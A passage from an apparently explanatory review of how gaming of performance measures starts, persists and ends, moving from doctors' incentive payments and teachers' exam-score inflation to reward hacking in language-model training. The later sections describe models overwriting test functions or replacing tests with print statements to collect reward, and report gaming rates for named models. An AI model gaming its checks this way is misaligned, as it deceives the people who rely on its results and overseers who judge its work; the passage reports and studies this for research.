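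The remaining indicator, flu vaccination for people with asthma, lost its payment because new evidence had cast doubt on the benefit. Practices then earned nothing for vaccinating about two thirds of these patients, who were too young and had no other condition that qualified for payment. Yet the vaccination rate stayed between 78 and 79 per cent for six years. Kontopantelis and colleagues suggested that the work had become routine for staff and that patients had come to expect it. They counted vaccine products as well as staff entries, so false recording is an unlikely explanation. Practices seem to have kept up a habit of vaccinating, rather than of gaming the measure, after losing the payment and part of the medical justification.

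*The impact of removing financial incentives from clinical quality indicators* (Lester, Schmittdiel and colleagues, 2010) used data from 35 medical centres in northern California run by Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care organisation. The share of diabetic patients screened for eye disease rose from 84.9 to 88.1 per cent during five years of incentive payments, then fell to 80.5 per cent in the four years after the payments stopped. Screening for cervical cancer fell from 78.0 to 74.3 per cent over five years without payments, and began to recover when they resumed.

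These figures come from automated records of eye-clinic visits and laboratory tests, so patients really were missing screenings. The decline was slow partly because of how screening was measured. A woman counted as screened if she'd had a smear test in the past 36 months, so if a centre suddenly did fewer tests, its rate would fall for three years before settling. The rate fell for five years, which suggests that the centres' efforts also weakened gradually.

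Kaiser paid its centres, and doctors' own incomes didn't depend on the results. When it stopped paying for eye screening, it also stopped sending the centres lists of patients who were due. It kept printing reminders for doctors and reporting each centre's results for cervical screening, though, after it stopped paying for that. Eye screening fell faster, probably in part because the centres lost the lists as well as the money.

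Performance seems to have fallen less in Medicare Advantage, the American government's health cover for older people provided through private insurers, even though more of the incentive was removed. The government rates each insurer's plans from one to five stars and bases bonuses of more than $3 billion a year on the ratings. In *Does Removing Financial Incentives Lead to Declines in Performance?*, Reid, Kommareddi and colleagues (2021) studied measures dropped from the ratings. A dropped measure no longer affected the bonus or appeared on the website where people choose a plan, although officials still monitored it and published the results elsewhere. Morales and colleagues list this among the studies that found no decline. They suggest that the incentive was only one part of a wider effort to improve care, and that the other parts kept performance up.

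In Tower Hamlets, east London, practices could leave the national scheme without losing money if they joined a local one that rewarded more rounded care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, found that 29 of the 36 practices left and that their performance on the national indicators fell slightly. These practices chose to leave and still had a reason to look after the same patients, so their small decline is a poor guide to what happens when a government simply stops paying.

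Much of the disagreement between these studies is therefore due to differences in what support remained after the payment ended. Performance held up where another payment, a reminder system or a wider programme still supported the work, but collapsed where an entry took effort, served little purpose apart from payment and had no other support. When payment returns, performance recovers in the work itself as well as in the records. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) examined checks on the weight, cholesterol and drinking of people with serious mental illness. It found that uptake changed at once both when the British scheme stopped paying for the checks and when it started again.

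### A bonus in Kenya and rankings in Wales

Unlike any of the medical studies, a school experiment in rural Kenya had an audit measure that could show how much gaming there was to begin with. Researchers chose 50 of 100 primary schools at random and offered their teachers rewards based on pupils' exam results, with a penalty for each pupil who missed the exams. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports that pupils in these schools scored higher on the exams that determined the rewards. Their teachers held more exam preparation sessions but didn't come to work more often or set more homework.

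Pupils in both groups of schools also took exams that did not affect the rewards. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2012) report in a later review of the trial that pupils in the reward schools did not do significantly better on these exams. After the programme ended, their advantage on the rewarded exams disappeared.

The gain was therefore mostly specific to the rewarded exams, and it disappeared when the reward ended. If teachers had kept preparing pupils for those exams as intensively as before, scores should have stayed higher, whether or not the pupils had learned anything lasting. So teachers seem to have stopped or cut back a lot, as the cost-benefit explanation predicts. The random choice of schools rules out most other explanations. But the programme ran for only two years, which is little time to form a habit, and extra sessions take up teachers' time, so they had good reason to stop.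 A trick that takes no effort to continue might last longer. The lack of significant differences also doesn't rule out small remaining effects.

Until 2001, the government published tables of secondary schools' exam results in both England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into rankings. Wales then stopped, withdrawing publicity rather than money, while England continued. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2013) compared similar schools in the two countries and found that Welsh pupils made markedly less progress by the age of 16 after the change, except in the best quarter of schools, where there was no effect.

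After Wales stopped publishing school rankings in 2001, its GCSE results fell behind England's. This is good evidence that rankings affected exam scores, but the rankings were based on the same exam. Welsh teachers may have taught less well once parents couldn't compare schools. They may also have stopped coaching pupils near the grade boundaries, or English schools may have got better at it. Any of these would leave Wales behind. Pupils still needed good grades for jobs and further study, so Welsh teachers still had some reason to prepare them for the exam. To find out how much of the gap reflects learning rather than coaching, researchers would need a separate test that pupils in both countries took before and after 2001.

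### How often gaming itself faded

Rewarded performance fell after most of these withdrawals, but only the Kenyan trial comes close to showing that gaming fell. It had a control group, an audit measure and results from after the reward ended. However, the gaming in that trial was exam preparation, which teachers could have seen as part of their job rather than as cheating.

The British results are consistent with gaming fading, and some practices probably did stop ticking boxes for work they hadn't done. But nobody measured how many ticks were false before the payments ended, so there is no baseline for calculating a fall. At Kaiser Permanente, the records captured tests and visits that had taken place, so the decline there was in care. Steady performance, as with flu vaccination, isn't evidence of persistent gaming, because most of the activity appears to have been genuine.

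Individual blood pressure readings from Scotland could help show whether staff had been adjusting numbers to meet the target. If they had, the cluster of readings at exactly the target value should have shrunk after April 2016, while the English cluster remained. A drop in honest recording would instead reduce the number of readings across the whole range. Morales and colleagues had only each practice's totals, which can't show such a cluster. They recommended that officials keep collecting data after a payment ends and check how intensively doctors prescribe blood pressure drugs, which is much harder to adjust than a number typed into a record.

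## Gaming that outlasts its incentive, and what ends it

Gaming persists, in the strict sense, if the reward for it has gone, people can still do it, and they carry on. Few of the cases so far meet all three conditions. Nobody knows how many of the British doctors' entries were false to begin with, and teachers who stop drilling for an abolished exam have lost both the reward and the opportunity to game.

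### Four carriers of persistence

If gaming outlasts its reward, it may persist as one person's habit, a norm that colleagues share, or an organisational routine such as a marking rule. Past gaming can also have lasting effects on the people whose scores it changed. Staff turnover helps to tell these possibilities apart.

| Carrier | Example | What happens if all the staff leave |
|---|---|---|
| Individual habit | A teacher rounds up narrow fails without thinking about it | It leaves with the teacher |
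| Shared norm | Teachers in a department expect one another to help a pupil who is a mark short | It ends, unless the newcomers arrived early enough to pick it up |
| Organisational routine | Staff must re-mark every paper just below the pass mark | It continues, because new staff follow the same rule |
| Lasting effects on the people measured | A pupil has a diploma because a teacher altered a mark | Nothing changes |

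The lasting effects continue without anyone doing anything, so they aren't gaming, but they may matter more to the affected pupils than the gaming did.

### Late parents and honest passengers

The best-known example of behaviour that outlasted an incentive comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Their contracts set a four o'clock closing time but no penalty for late pickup. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late parents for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then began charging 10 shekels, about $2.70, per child when parents were at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, these centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre per week.

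| | Before the fine (4 weeks) | During the fine (12 weeks) | After the fine (4 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The six centres averaged 6.5 late pickups in the first week of the fine, slightly fewer than before, but 17.2 in the fourth week.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they can't tell from their data which is right. Parents may have held back at first because they didn't know whether the centre would, for example, expel a child who was picked up late too often. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they faced, and they still knew this after the centres cancelled the fine. Alternatively, the fine may have changed a norm, so that parents began to see the teacher's extra time as a service they could buy rather than a favour. The gradual rise fits the first explanation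 well, since parents would have tested the centres' reaction a little at a time, but a norm could also take a few weeks to change.

The case of the late parents shows that cancelling an incentive may not bring back the earlier behaviour, at least within four weeks, because people remember what they learned from it. A school district that punishes altered answer sheets with a mild reprimand might likewise teach its staff that the penalty for cheating is small. Coming late isn't specification gaming, though, because the centres weren't scoring parents on anything. It also isn't persistence in the strict sense, because late parents got some extra time before, during and after the fine, so the benefit of being late never went away.

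Checks can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. For *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty* (2021), Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval observed who validated a ticket on buses and trams in Lyon, then followed passengers into the street. An actor pretended to pick up a five-euro note behind the passenger and asked whether they had dropped it. Among fare dodgers, 53 per cent took the note after a ride without a ticket inspection and 67 per cent after a ride with one. Among passengers with a valid ticket, the share rose from 32 to 51 per cent. The ticket holders had paid no fine, so they weren't trying to recover a loss.

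Galeotti and colleagues suspect that large inspection teams weaken the norm of honesty by making fare dodging look common. Inspected ticket holders took the banknote more often when the team was larger. But one estimate implies that the largest teams raised the chance by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible, so the team-size estimates deserve little weight. In a separate survey, ticket holders who had just been inspected didn't rate fare dodging as any more common than other ticket holders did. The basic effect of an inspection is better supported, although inspectors didn't choose their routes entirely at random. The experiment shows that a check can affect honesty in another setting, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because the actors approached passengers right after the ride.

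### Near misses in New York

New York's Regents examinations are a more relevant case, because teachers inflated scores for years without any obvious reward for themselves. To graduate from high school, pupils needed at least 55 out of 100, and later 65, in each of five core subjects. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, and the state required them to re-mark mathematics and science papers that scored between 60 and 64.

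One more essay point could turn a fail into a pass on the June 2009 English exam. Among pupils with 17 correct multiple-choice answers, one with 15 essay points scored 63 and one with 16 scored 67.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues measured how far scores bunched at the pass marks. They found that between 2004 and 2010, teachers in New York City lifted 43.9 per cent of near misses over a pass mark, or about 6 per cent of all core exams. No sizeable group of schools had a rate anywhere near zero. Teachers can't just have been correcting marking errors, unless they corrected only the errors that hurt pupils, and only as far as the pass mark. The city's younger pupils also took high-stakes tests, but the state marked those centrally, and their scores show no bunching at the cutoff.

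Pressure on schools is an obvious possible explanation. Federal sanctions began in 2002–03, and a few years later the city started grading its schools from A to F, with both systems based partly on Regents results. The table shows how often teachers inflated scores just below a cutoff under more and less pressure.

| Comparison | More pressure | Less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| After both systems began (2008–10) and before either (2001–02) | 42.4% | 60.0% |
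| Schools that missed the federal target and schools that met it | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| Schools the city graded D or F and schools it graded A or B | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Schools offered a staff bonus and schools in the control group | 41.3% | 44.2% |

None of these comparisons suggests that pressure made much difference. The last is the most convincing because it comes from a randomised experiment, which offered schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. In Chicago, by contrast, cheating in weak classrooms rose with the stakes. Perhaps a Chicago teacher who altered answer sheets knew it was cheating and needed a strong reason, while a New York teacher could think of an extra essay point as generous marking.

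Dee and colleagues conclude that score inflation may have been a "cultural norm" and that altruism was an important motive, since teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Within the same school, though, teachers were less likely to raise a near-miss score if the pupil had a record of bad behaviour or frequent absence.

The state gradually abolished the diploma that required only 55, and by 2010 that lower pass mark mattered to almost no one taking the exams. As the mark lost its importance, teachers became less likely to turn a 53 into a 55, which is limited evidence that the practice had not become automatic. Inflation at 65 became more common, and in June 2010 teachers lifted between 62 and 73 per cent of near misses at that mark.

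Teachers therefore seem to have followed their pupils' rewards quite closely and ignored their own. The Regents are a poor example of persistence because the reward that mattered, the pupil's diploma, was there all along. The gaming faded at a score of 55, where that reward did disappear.

### Who carried the practice

Some departments inflated much more than others, and these differences lasted for years if the teachers stayed. Dee and colleagues compared inflation in each subject in each school between 2004–06 and 2007–09. Suppose the share of near misses a department inflated was 10 percentage points above average in the first period. Their estimates imply that it would still be about 9 points above average in the second if all the department's teachers had stayed, but less than 1 point above if all had left.

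Rates in different subjects at the same school were mostly weakly correlated, but the rates for the two history exams, which the same teachers probably marked, had a correlation of 0.78. Both results suggest that the differences came more from the habits of particular teachers, or norms among small groups of them, than from school-wide routines.

However, this comparison can explain only why some departments inflated more than others. The state's rule about marking near misses twice applied in every school, so it could have raised inflation everywhere without causing differences between schools. Staff turnover would not have weakened its effect.

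### How it ended

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* published analyses of the suspicious scores. In May the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers, beginning with the June exams. The city then moved marking to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked the papers. About half of the high schools tried this in June 2012, and the rest followed by June 2013. The table shows the share of scores just short of 65 that teachers inflated.

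| June exams | Schools that moved to central marking in 2012 | Schools that moved by 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central marking in the first group only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

Inflation fell by about 80 per cent after the ban, but some of that drop may be due to newspaper coverage, which showed teachers that anyone with the data could detect it. In schools that still marked their own exams, the remaining inflation hardly changed over the next year. It disappeared only when teachers stopped marking their own school's exams. Pupils needed 65 to graduate throughout. Nobody tried central marking without the ban, so it isn't clear whether central marking alone would have been enough.

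It's harder to tell whether schools found another way to get these pupils through. Many more pupils retook the exam, which was the aim of the rules, and some then scored 75 or higher. They had probably learned more, but coaching for the retake would also have raised their scores, and there was no audit measure to tell learning from coaching.

The reforms also let Dee and colleagues estimate how score inflation had affected pupils. They compared pupils who scored near the pass mark with pupils safely above it, before and after the change. An inflated score made a pupil 16.7 percentage points more likely to graduate but 9.8 points less likely to complete the courses for an advanced diploma, apparently because the pupil never had to go back and learn the basics. The second estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 5.1 points.

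Dee and colleagues estimate that of every 100 pupils who narrowly failed after the reforms but would have passed before them, about 50 retook the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary diploma. Another 23 never passed, but wouldn't have graduated anyway. Ending the gaming hurt about 17, who missed out on a diploma that an inflated score would have given them, and helped about 10, who went on to advanced courses they would not otherwise have taken.

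### Cameras in Romania

Romanian pupils take the Baccalaureate at the end of high school, and universities rely heavily on the results. *Fighting Corruption in Education*, by Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, describes two kinds of bribe that families paid. A class might collect money so that supervisors would ignore cheating or help with it. Richer families could also pay an examiner privately to raise a mark or swap the paper for a correct one.

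After a scandal in 2010, the government threatened corrupt teachers with dismissal and prison, and barred pupils caught cheating from retaking the exam for at least a year. In 2011, 25 of the 42 counties also put cameras in their exam centres, and the other 17 did so in 2012. The pass rate fell from 81 per cent in 2009 to 48 per cent in 2011, partly because changes in 2010 made the exam harder to pass. Borcan and colleagues estimated that the cameras lowered a pupil's chance of passing by 9.5 percentage points, on top of the effect of the threats. The cameras did not change scores on an oral exam in Romanian that didn't count towards the result, so the pupils had probably not become weaker.

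Neighbouring Moldova introduced similar threats in 2012, and its pass rate slipped from above 90 per cent to 88. When it added cameras in 2013, the rate dropped to 68 per cent. In Romania, however, scores fell sharply even in the counties that had no cameras yet, so threats may work without them. The Romanian threats were more believable, because many teachers had gone on trial after the 2010 exam.

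Cameras can deter cheating in the exam room but not private payments to examiners, so families with money could have switched to private bribes. The cameras lowered the pass rate by 14.3 points among poor pupils and by 8.1 among others, as one would expect if only richer families could switch. Borcan and colleagues prefer another explanation, that poor pupils had benefited from the collective cheating without paying for it and so lost more when it stopped. But they had no direct evidence on private bribes after 2011 and couldn't rule out a switch.

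### Computers in Indonesia and monitors in China

Indonesia removed the opportunity more thoroughly. In many schools, teachers and pupils had shared answer sheets during the national exams. From 2015 the government gradually moved the exams onto computers, which made leaked answer sheets useless. RISE (2020), an education research programme, describes how the new system drew questions from a server and gave each pupil a different version.

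*Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) found that scores dropped by 0.5 standard deviations when schools switched the exam to computers. The drop was larger in schools whose earlier answer patterns had looked suspicious. It was about the same in schools with and without a computer lab, so unfamiliarity with computers is unlikely to be the main cause. Berkhout and colleagues noted in a 2019 presentation that the exam was a condition for graduation only until 2016, so the stakes also changed during these years. But that change was national, whereas schools switched at different times.

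In districts where many schools had switched, the remaining paper-based schools cheated less, so cheating does not seem to have simply moved to them. Suryadarma, Pradhan and colleagues, in *From Cheating to Learning*, an earlier version of the study, took this as a sign that cheating had become less socially acceptable. If so, a shared norm weakened once enough people could no longer follow it. A simpler possibility is that answer sheets became harder to get when fewer schools in the district had any use for them.

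*From Cheating to Learning* also reported that scores rebounded within two years of the switch. Pupils may have started studying more because they could no longer cheat. They may also have got used to the new format, as happens after most changes of test, or found new ways to cheat. A separate test without stakes would help to distinguish these explanations.

China's air-pollution figures are a similar case outside education. Local officials were responsible for air quality and could influence the readings until the central government automated the monitoring stations. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022) that reported levels of PM10, a common measure of airborne particles, rose by 35 per cent immediately after automation and stayed higher. Cities automated on different dates, so it's very unlikely that the air simply got worse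 each time. Some tampering continued in a different form. In 2016 officials in Xi'an blocked the air intakes of automatic monitors with cotton gauze, and a court later convicted them.

### Removing the reward or removing the opportunity

To stop gaming by removing its reward, officials have to know which reward people are responding to. If New York had abolished its school grades to stop score inflation, teachers would probably have kept inflating scores to help their pupils. Central marking worked without anyone having to determine the teachers' motives. It also took effect at the next exam, whereas Scottish doctors' recording of mental health care plans was still declining three years after the payments ended.

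But removing the opportunity leaves people with a motive to look for another loophole. Both explanations of gaming predict that the old trick would return if the opportunity did, but none of these studies covers a place that restored the opportunity. The New York evidence on turnover suggests that much would depend on how many of the original teachers remained.

Some gaming also uses the same opportunities as honest work. Removing the chance to coach pupils would mean removing the lessons too, so cameras and central marking do little to stop the slow score inflation seen in Chicago and Texas.

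## How gaming starts and spreads while a language model is trained

When Chicago attached consequences to test scores, cheating rose in weak classrooms, where teachers had the most to gain. A language model in training has no job or bonus to lose, so it's less clear what raising the stakes would mean. Increasing the reward is the obvious way to raise them, but multiplying every reward by ten has no effect under one of the most common training methods.

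### Why a bigger reward changes nothing

The method described earlier, which compares several rollouts of the same task, is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The earlier example left out its rescaling step, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a rollout with reward $r$, the full push, called the advantage, is

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

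The mean and standard deviation come from the rollouts of that one task. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 0.5 for a program that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests. In one of four rollouts, the model rewrites the tests so that anything passes. In the other three, it tries to solve the task legitimately and fails.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Reward × 10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
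| Rewrites the tests | 3.5 | +1.73 | 35 | +1.73 |
| Each honest failure | 0.5 | −0.58 | 5 | −0.58 |

Multiplying the rewards by ten raises the mean from 1.25 to 12.5 and the standard deviation from 1.3 to 13, so the factor of ten cancels out when the method divides by the standard deviation. Developers can still increase one test's influence by giving it more weight than the other parts of the reward. Some versions of the method skip the division, and then the size of the reward can matter.

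The advantage of gaming depends on how the other rollouts do. If one of the three honest attempts succeeds, the advantage drops from 1.73 to 1.00. If all three succeed, it drops to zero. In general, when a share $q$ of the rollouts earns the high reward, each of those rollouts has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. Training therefore reinforces gaming most strongly on tasks where honest attempts usually fail.

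A model can learn to game its reward even when a correct answer would earn more. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer patients' medical questions. An answer that matched a doctor's earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer that matched the patient's own suggestion earned 0.5. The model learned to agree with patients, which Wong and colleagues call a suboptimal strategy. But at the start it was right on only about a quarter of the questions, and the patients' suggestions were right half the time. Always agreeing would earn 0.75 on average, about three times the reward for being right on a quarter of the questions.

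### How fast a rare trick spreads

The learning equation used earlier, in which the log-odds of gaming change at the rate $\eta\,p(1-p)(R_g - R_h)$, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. If gaming always earns $R_g$ and honest work always earns a lower $R_h$, the standard deviation in a large group is $(R_g - R_h)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it gives

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

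The size of the reward gap no longer matters, as long as gaming earns more. It matters again if honest work succeeds only some of the time, because the rewards for honest work then vary too. A rare trick also spreads faster, because the square root of a small fraction is much larger than the fraction itself. Gaming now takes 3.7 times as long to rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent as it does from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, down from about eight times.

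Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from a company that hosts model training, includes an experiment that can serve as a rough check. The company's researchers asked a model with 1 billion parameters for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using one particular word that the prompt didn't mention. The table shows how many training steps it took for half of the stories to contain the word. Both predictions take the 11 steps for "forgotten" as given.

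| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps observed | Predicted without the division | Predicted with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 27 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 51 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 220 | 63 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Just over 100 | 421 | 87 |

The corrected equation does much better, though it predicts too slow a rise for "midnight" and too fast a rise for "Tuesday". Only 0.16 per cent of stories contain "Tuesday", so it appears in a batch of 128 about once in five steps, and the equation ignores this waiting time. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks spread slowly but are not safe. That's fair for a hack that turns up every few steps, but it doesn't cover one so unlikely that it never appears in a rollout during the whole run.

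### Failure, retreat and return

Gaming doesn't always rise steadily. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems, with the same rewards as in the four-rollout example. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though nobody had told them to. Each step used 256 rollouts. Both models went through the same phases with all five random seeds.

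| Training steps | What the rollouts did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Many replaced the tests with tests of their own | Most failed, because the programs couldn't pass the new tests either |
| 10 to 25 | Most tried to solve the problem | Few succeeded |
| From 25 | Most replaced the tests with print statements, which can't fail | Gaming dominated the rest of training |

Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but much of it may have been ordinary programming. A programmer who writes a function and then a few real tests for it would produce something very similar. These rewrites earned no more than a failed honest attempt, while the occasional correct solution earned 3.5, so training moved the models towards solving problems. The hacking that returned after step 25 used a different and much more effective trick, print statements, which earn 3.5 every time.

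Wu and Tang suggest that the better version appeared only then because the honest attempts in between had indirectly taught the models what a passing output looks like. Another possible explanation is that print statements took that long to turn up often enough for training to reinforce them. Wu and Tang's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Wu and Tang tested whether the models returned to gaming because they rarely succeeded honestly. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and did not return to gaming, while Llama solved fewer and did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct rollouts could count in each update, trying caps from 50 down to 10. The tighter the cap, the sooner both models returned to gaming. The cap is the better test because the problems stay the same. But it also gives a model less practice at programming, so the result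 could come from lower skill as well as from lower reward.

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini gamed 99.9 per cent of the test problems and Llama 78.9 per cent. With the loophole removed, they solved only 1.2 and 1.9 per cent. The same models trained without a loophole solved 15.2 and 6.8 per cent, so the loophole had kept them from learning most of what they could have learned.

### Harder tasks, more gaming

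Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty on a larger scale, with ten runs on a hard set of 992 programming problems and ten on an easy set of the same size. The prompt named the function that would check the answer, run_tests(), and the model could replace it by defining its own function with that name. Qwen3-4B could initially solve about 20 per cent of the hard set and 49 per cent of the easy set. They counted a run as reward hacking once gamed answers outnumbered correct ones. All ten runs on the hard set reached that point, compared with six of the ten on the easy set, where it came about 70 steps later on average.

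To test whether easy problems only delay gaming, Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 steps to 800. The rates of gaming hardly changed, so the effect was more than a delay, at least over that period. In a separate experiment, they gave partial credit for each test passed, which raises the average reward, so a gamed answer exceeds it by less. The first gamed answers got smaller advantages, but gaming started only slightly later, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

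Gaming can also spread faster when a task is too easy. Prime Intellect trained its model to write short texts under rules such as "no commas", with a hidden reward for the word "silver". When the visible reward required following every rule at once, which the model almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps. Reaching that level took 47 steps when the visible reward depended only on the easiest rule, which the model already followed, and 77 steps when it was the average score across seven rules, which the model could keep improving. A ban on the letter "v", which rules out "silver", also encouraged the hack because it made a good visible score harder to reach.

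This is consistent with Wong and colleagues' findings because the two loopholes work differently. The word "silver" adds a bonus on top of the honest reward, so the model still gains from using it even when every text follows the rules. Rewriting the tests only substitutes for a correct solution, so a model that can already solve the problem gains nothing by it. Easy tasks should therefore protect against loopholes that substitute for the work, but not against ones that add to its reward.

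Task difficulty also affects gaming after training. Thaman gave 13 finished models harder versions of the same tasks, with the loopholes unchanged. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and every model gamed more. The gaming rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from zero to 1.2 per cent, which is too small a change to mean much on its own.

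### Whether the trick turns up at all

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by RL on their arithmetic game. Only two learned to exploit its loophole, while the other six got better at the game.

Khalifa and colleagues next had the models imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before RL. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2 per cent that passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not gamed the check under RL alone, gamed it 96 per cent of the time after imitation and RL. It rewrote the checker, as some of the examples did, while a smaller model that had found a trick without examples changed the target number instead. Llama-3.1-8B did not game the check even after training on the examples.

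In three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total number of examples at 2,000. Gaming started earliest when 10 or 20 per cent of the examples showed cheating, and latest when 5 per cent did. With these examples, models don't have to discover the trick themselves, and the reward is then enough to spread it.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that Qwen 3 models learned to game very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The smaller Qwen3-4B learned to game readily in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the loopholes probably explain much of the gap. EleutherAI used 26 kinds, some of which took ingenuity to work out from hints in the problem. Wong and colleagues' loophole involved writing a function called run_tests(), which a coding model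 might do anyway, particularly after a prompt has mentioned it.

### Predicting the onset

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) examined whether it is possible to predict when gaming will take over. They recorded 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models on programming problems, using 33 recipes that differed in factors such as model size, problem order, the number of rollouts per problem and learning rate. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts game.

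A model that gamed more before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. In the forest stories, more common words always took over faster, but Prime Intellect changed only the word. Across different models and recipes, other influences can outweigh the starting rate, and even repeated runs of the same recipe reached onset at different steps.

Gaming started earlier when the easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with a trick the model has already found. Using a set of easier problems reduces gaming, but putting the easy problems first in a mixed set can make it start sooner.

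More rollouts per problem also made gaming start earlier. A trick that appears in 1 per cent of rollouts has a 15 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 and a 47 per cent chance in a group of 64. However, Deng and colleagues measure onset in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per problem contains four times as many attempts as one with 16, so an earlier onset doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed fewer attempts.

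They then built a simulator, SimHack, which skips the model's billions of weights and tracks only three probabilities for each problem: a correct answer, a gamed one and anything else. At every step it does the following:

1. It picks the problems that the recipe schedules next and draws random outcomes from their current probabilities.
2. It weights each outcome by its advantage within the group, as GRPO does.
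3. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those it didn't pick. One part of the update strengthens or weakens whatever change training has already made. The other adds a new push, so a gamed answer to one problem can make gaming more likely on another.

The two-choice equation doesn't include that spread between problems. Deng and colleagues used real runs to estimate how strongly gaming spreads, and found that the problems that spread it most weren't simply those where the model took shortcuts most often. In one set of tasks, many of the answers that passed the visible examples contained ordinary mistakes. Only a few had the example answers written into the code, but that kind of answer eventually dominated training.

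Deng and colleagues fitted the SimHack simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict onset for eight recipes on the larger one. The typical error was 11.3 per cent. Using the median of five real runs of the same recipe as the prediction gave an error of 23.5 per cent, because runs vary so much that a median of five is unreliable. One recipe lowers both figures. Its error is exactly zero with either method, probably because its slow learning rate kept gaming from ever reaching half. Without it the errors are about 13 and 27 per cent, so the simulator is still clearly more accurate. Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose four new problem orders, and in real training onset came 96.6 per cent later on average with these than with four standard orders.

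### Two DeepSeek models

These experiments use small models and loopholes that the researchers knew about. Thaman's benchmark includes two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly by imitating example answers, while R1-Zero learned by RL. V3 gamed 0.6 per cent of the tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero gamed 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). The gap was similar in all four task families.

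The gap is too big to be chance, but it can't be attributed to RL alone, because everything else about the later training differed too. V3's training examples may have taught it to avoid shortcuts, which would explain part of the gap. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. Among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, those that rely most on RL for reasoning also game more. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, whose training also included RL, didn't game the standard tasks at all, so RL doesn't always produce a model that games often.

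### Sudden or gradual?

Researchers were already giving different answers about how gaming develops in 2022. Alexander Pan and colleagues reported that simulated agents' behaviour shifted abruptly as the agents became more capable, while Leo Gao and colleagues reported that the effects of optimising a learned reward too hard followed smooth curves.

In language models, the visible change is usually quick. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the hidden word stayed rare for a while, then spread to half of the texts in about 20 steps. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found a slower rise in a 14-billion-parameter model, with gaming climbing to about 65 per cent over the last 60 steps. The share of truly correct programs had peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent.

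Beigi and colleagues also looked for changes before the visible rise in gaming. At successive points in training, they showed programs to the model and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what the tests failed to check. The model's answers about correctness improved first, then its predictions about the tests, and then its explanations of how to exploit them, all before gaming became common. Models that scored high on these questions while they still gamed little tended to game a lot later. Scores also rose along with misbehaviour outside coding. A high score is a warning sign but doesn't prove that gaming has begun, because knowing what a test overlooks is also useful to an honest programmer.

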